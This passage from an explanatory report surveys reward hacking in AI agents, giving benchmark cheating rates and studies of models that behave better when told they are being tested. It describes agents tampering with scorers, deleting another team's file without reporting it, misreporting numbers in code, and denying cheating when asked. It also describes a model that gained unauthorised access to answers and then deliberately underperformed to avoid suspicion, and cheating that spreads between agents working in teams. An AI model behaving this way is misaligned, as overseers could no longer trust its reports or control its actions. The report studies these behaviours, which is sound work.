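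The o3 and Olmo 3 results are compatible with the prediction, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of environments with the same amount of compute, then measure the gap in each copy.

### Less cheating in the newest models

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Its reward-hacking benchmark reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report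 the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models, 0.8%. 何 (2026) reports in *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that handled 5,000 such tasks a day would cheat 40 times a day.

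These figures compare developers at one point in time, so they do not show that cheating has fallen. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared two successive Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts and Fable 5.2 in 34%. On a wider set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two had equal rates in Gray Swan's test. A model's cheating rate evidently depends heavily on which temptations the testers choose.

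The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that low rates in tests carry over to ordinary use. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 may behave better when the prompt indicates that it is being graded, which would be a form of reward-seeking that produces good behaviour. It may also have treated the line as a hint about what its user wanted. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

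Some of the remaining cheating was also hard to see. When the automatic grader flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. But the model had misreported numbers in its code, and the differences changed what the solution did. A test that relied on the model's reports would have missed this. Asking the model directly is also unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models in the UK institute's tests would not admit to cheating when asked.

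Højmark and colleagues cite a case of more deliberate concealment that Anthropic documented. Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution than it could have because a perfect score might look suspicious. They also cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though grading appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning.

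A lower rate of visible cheating still helps people who use these models on similar tasks. The reduction could come from training environments with fewer loopholes, which would remove the cause, or from models that recognise tests or hide what they do, in which case cheating might return wherever checks are weaker. In an alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed how serious a model's misalignment was. It has since added tests that directly target the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, and is removing training environments that reward misbehaviour. It expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

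Cheating rates measured on single agents may also be too low for agents that work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.
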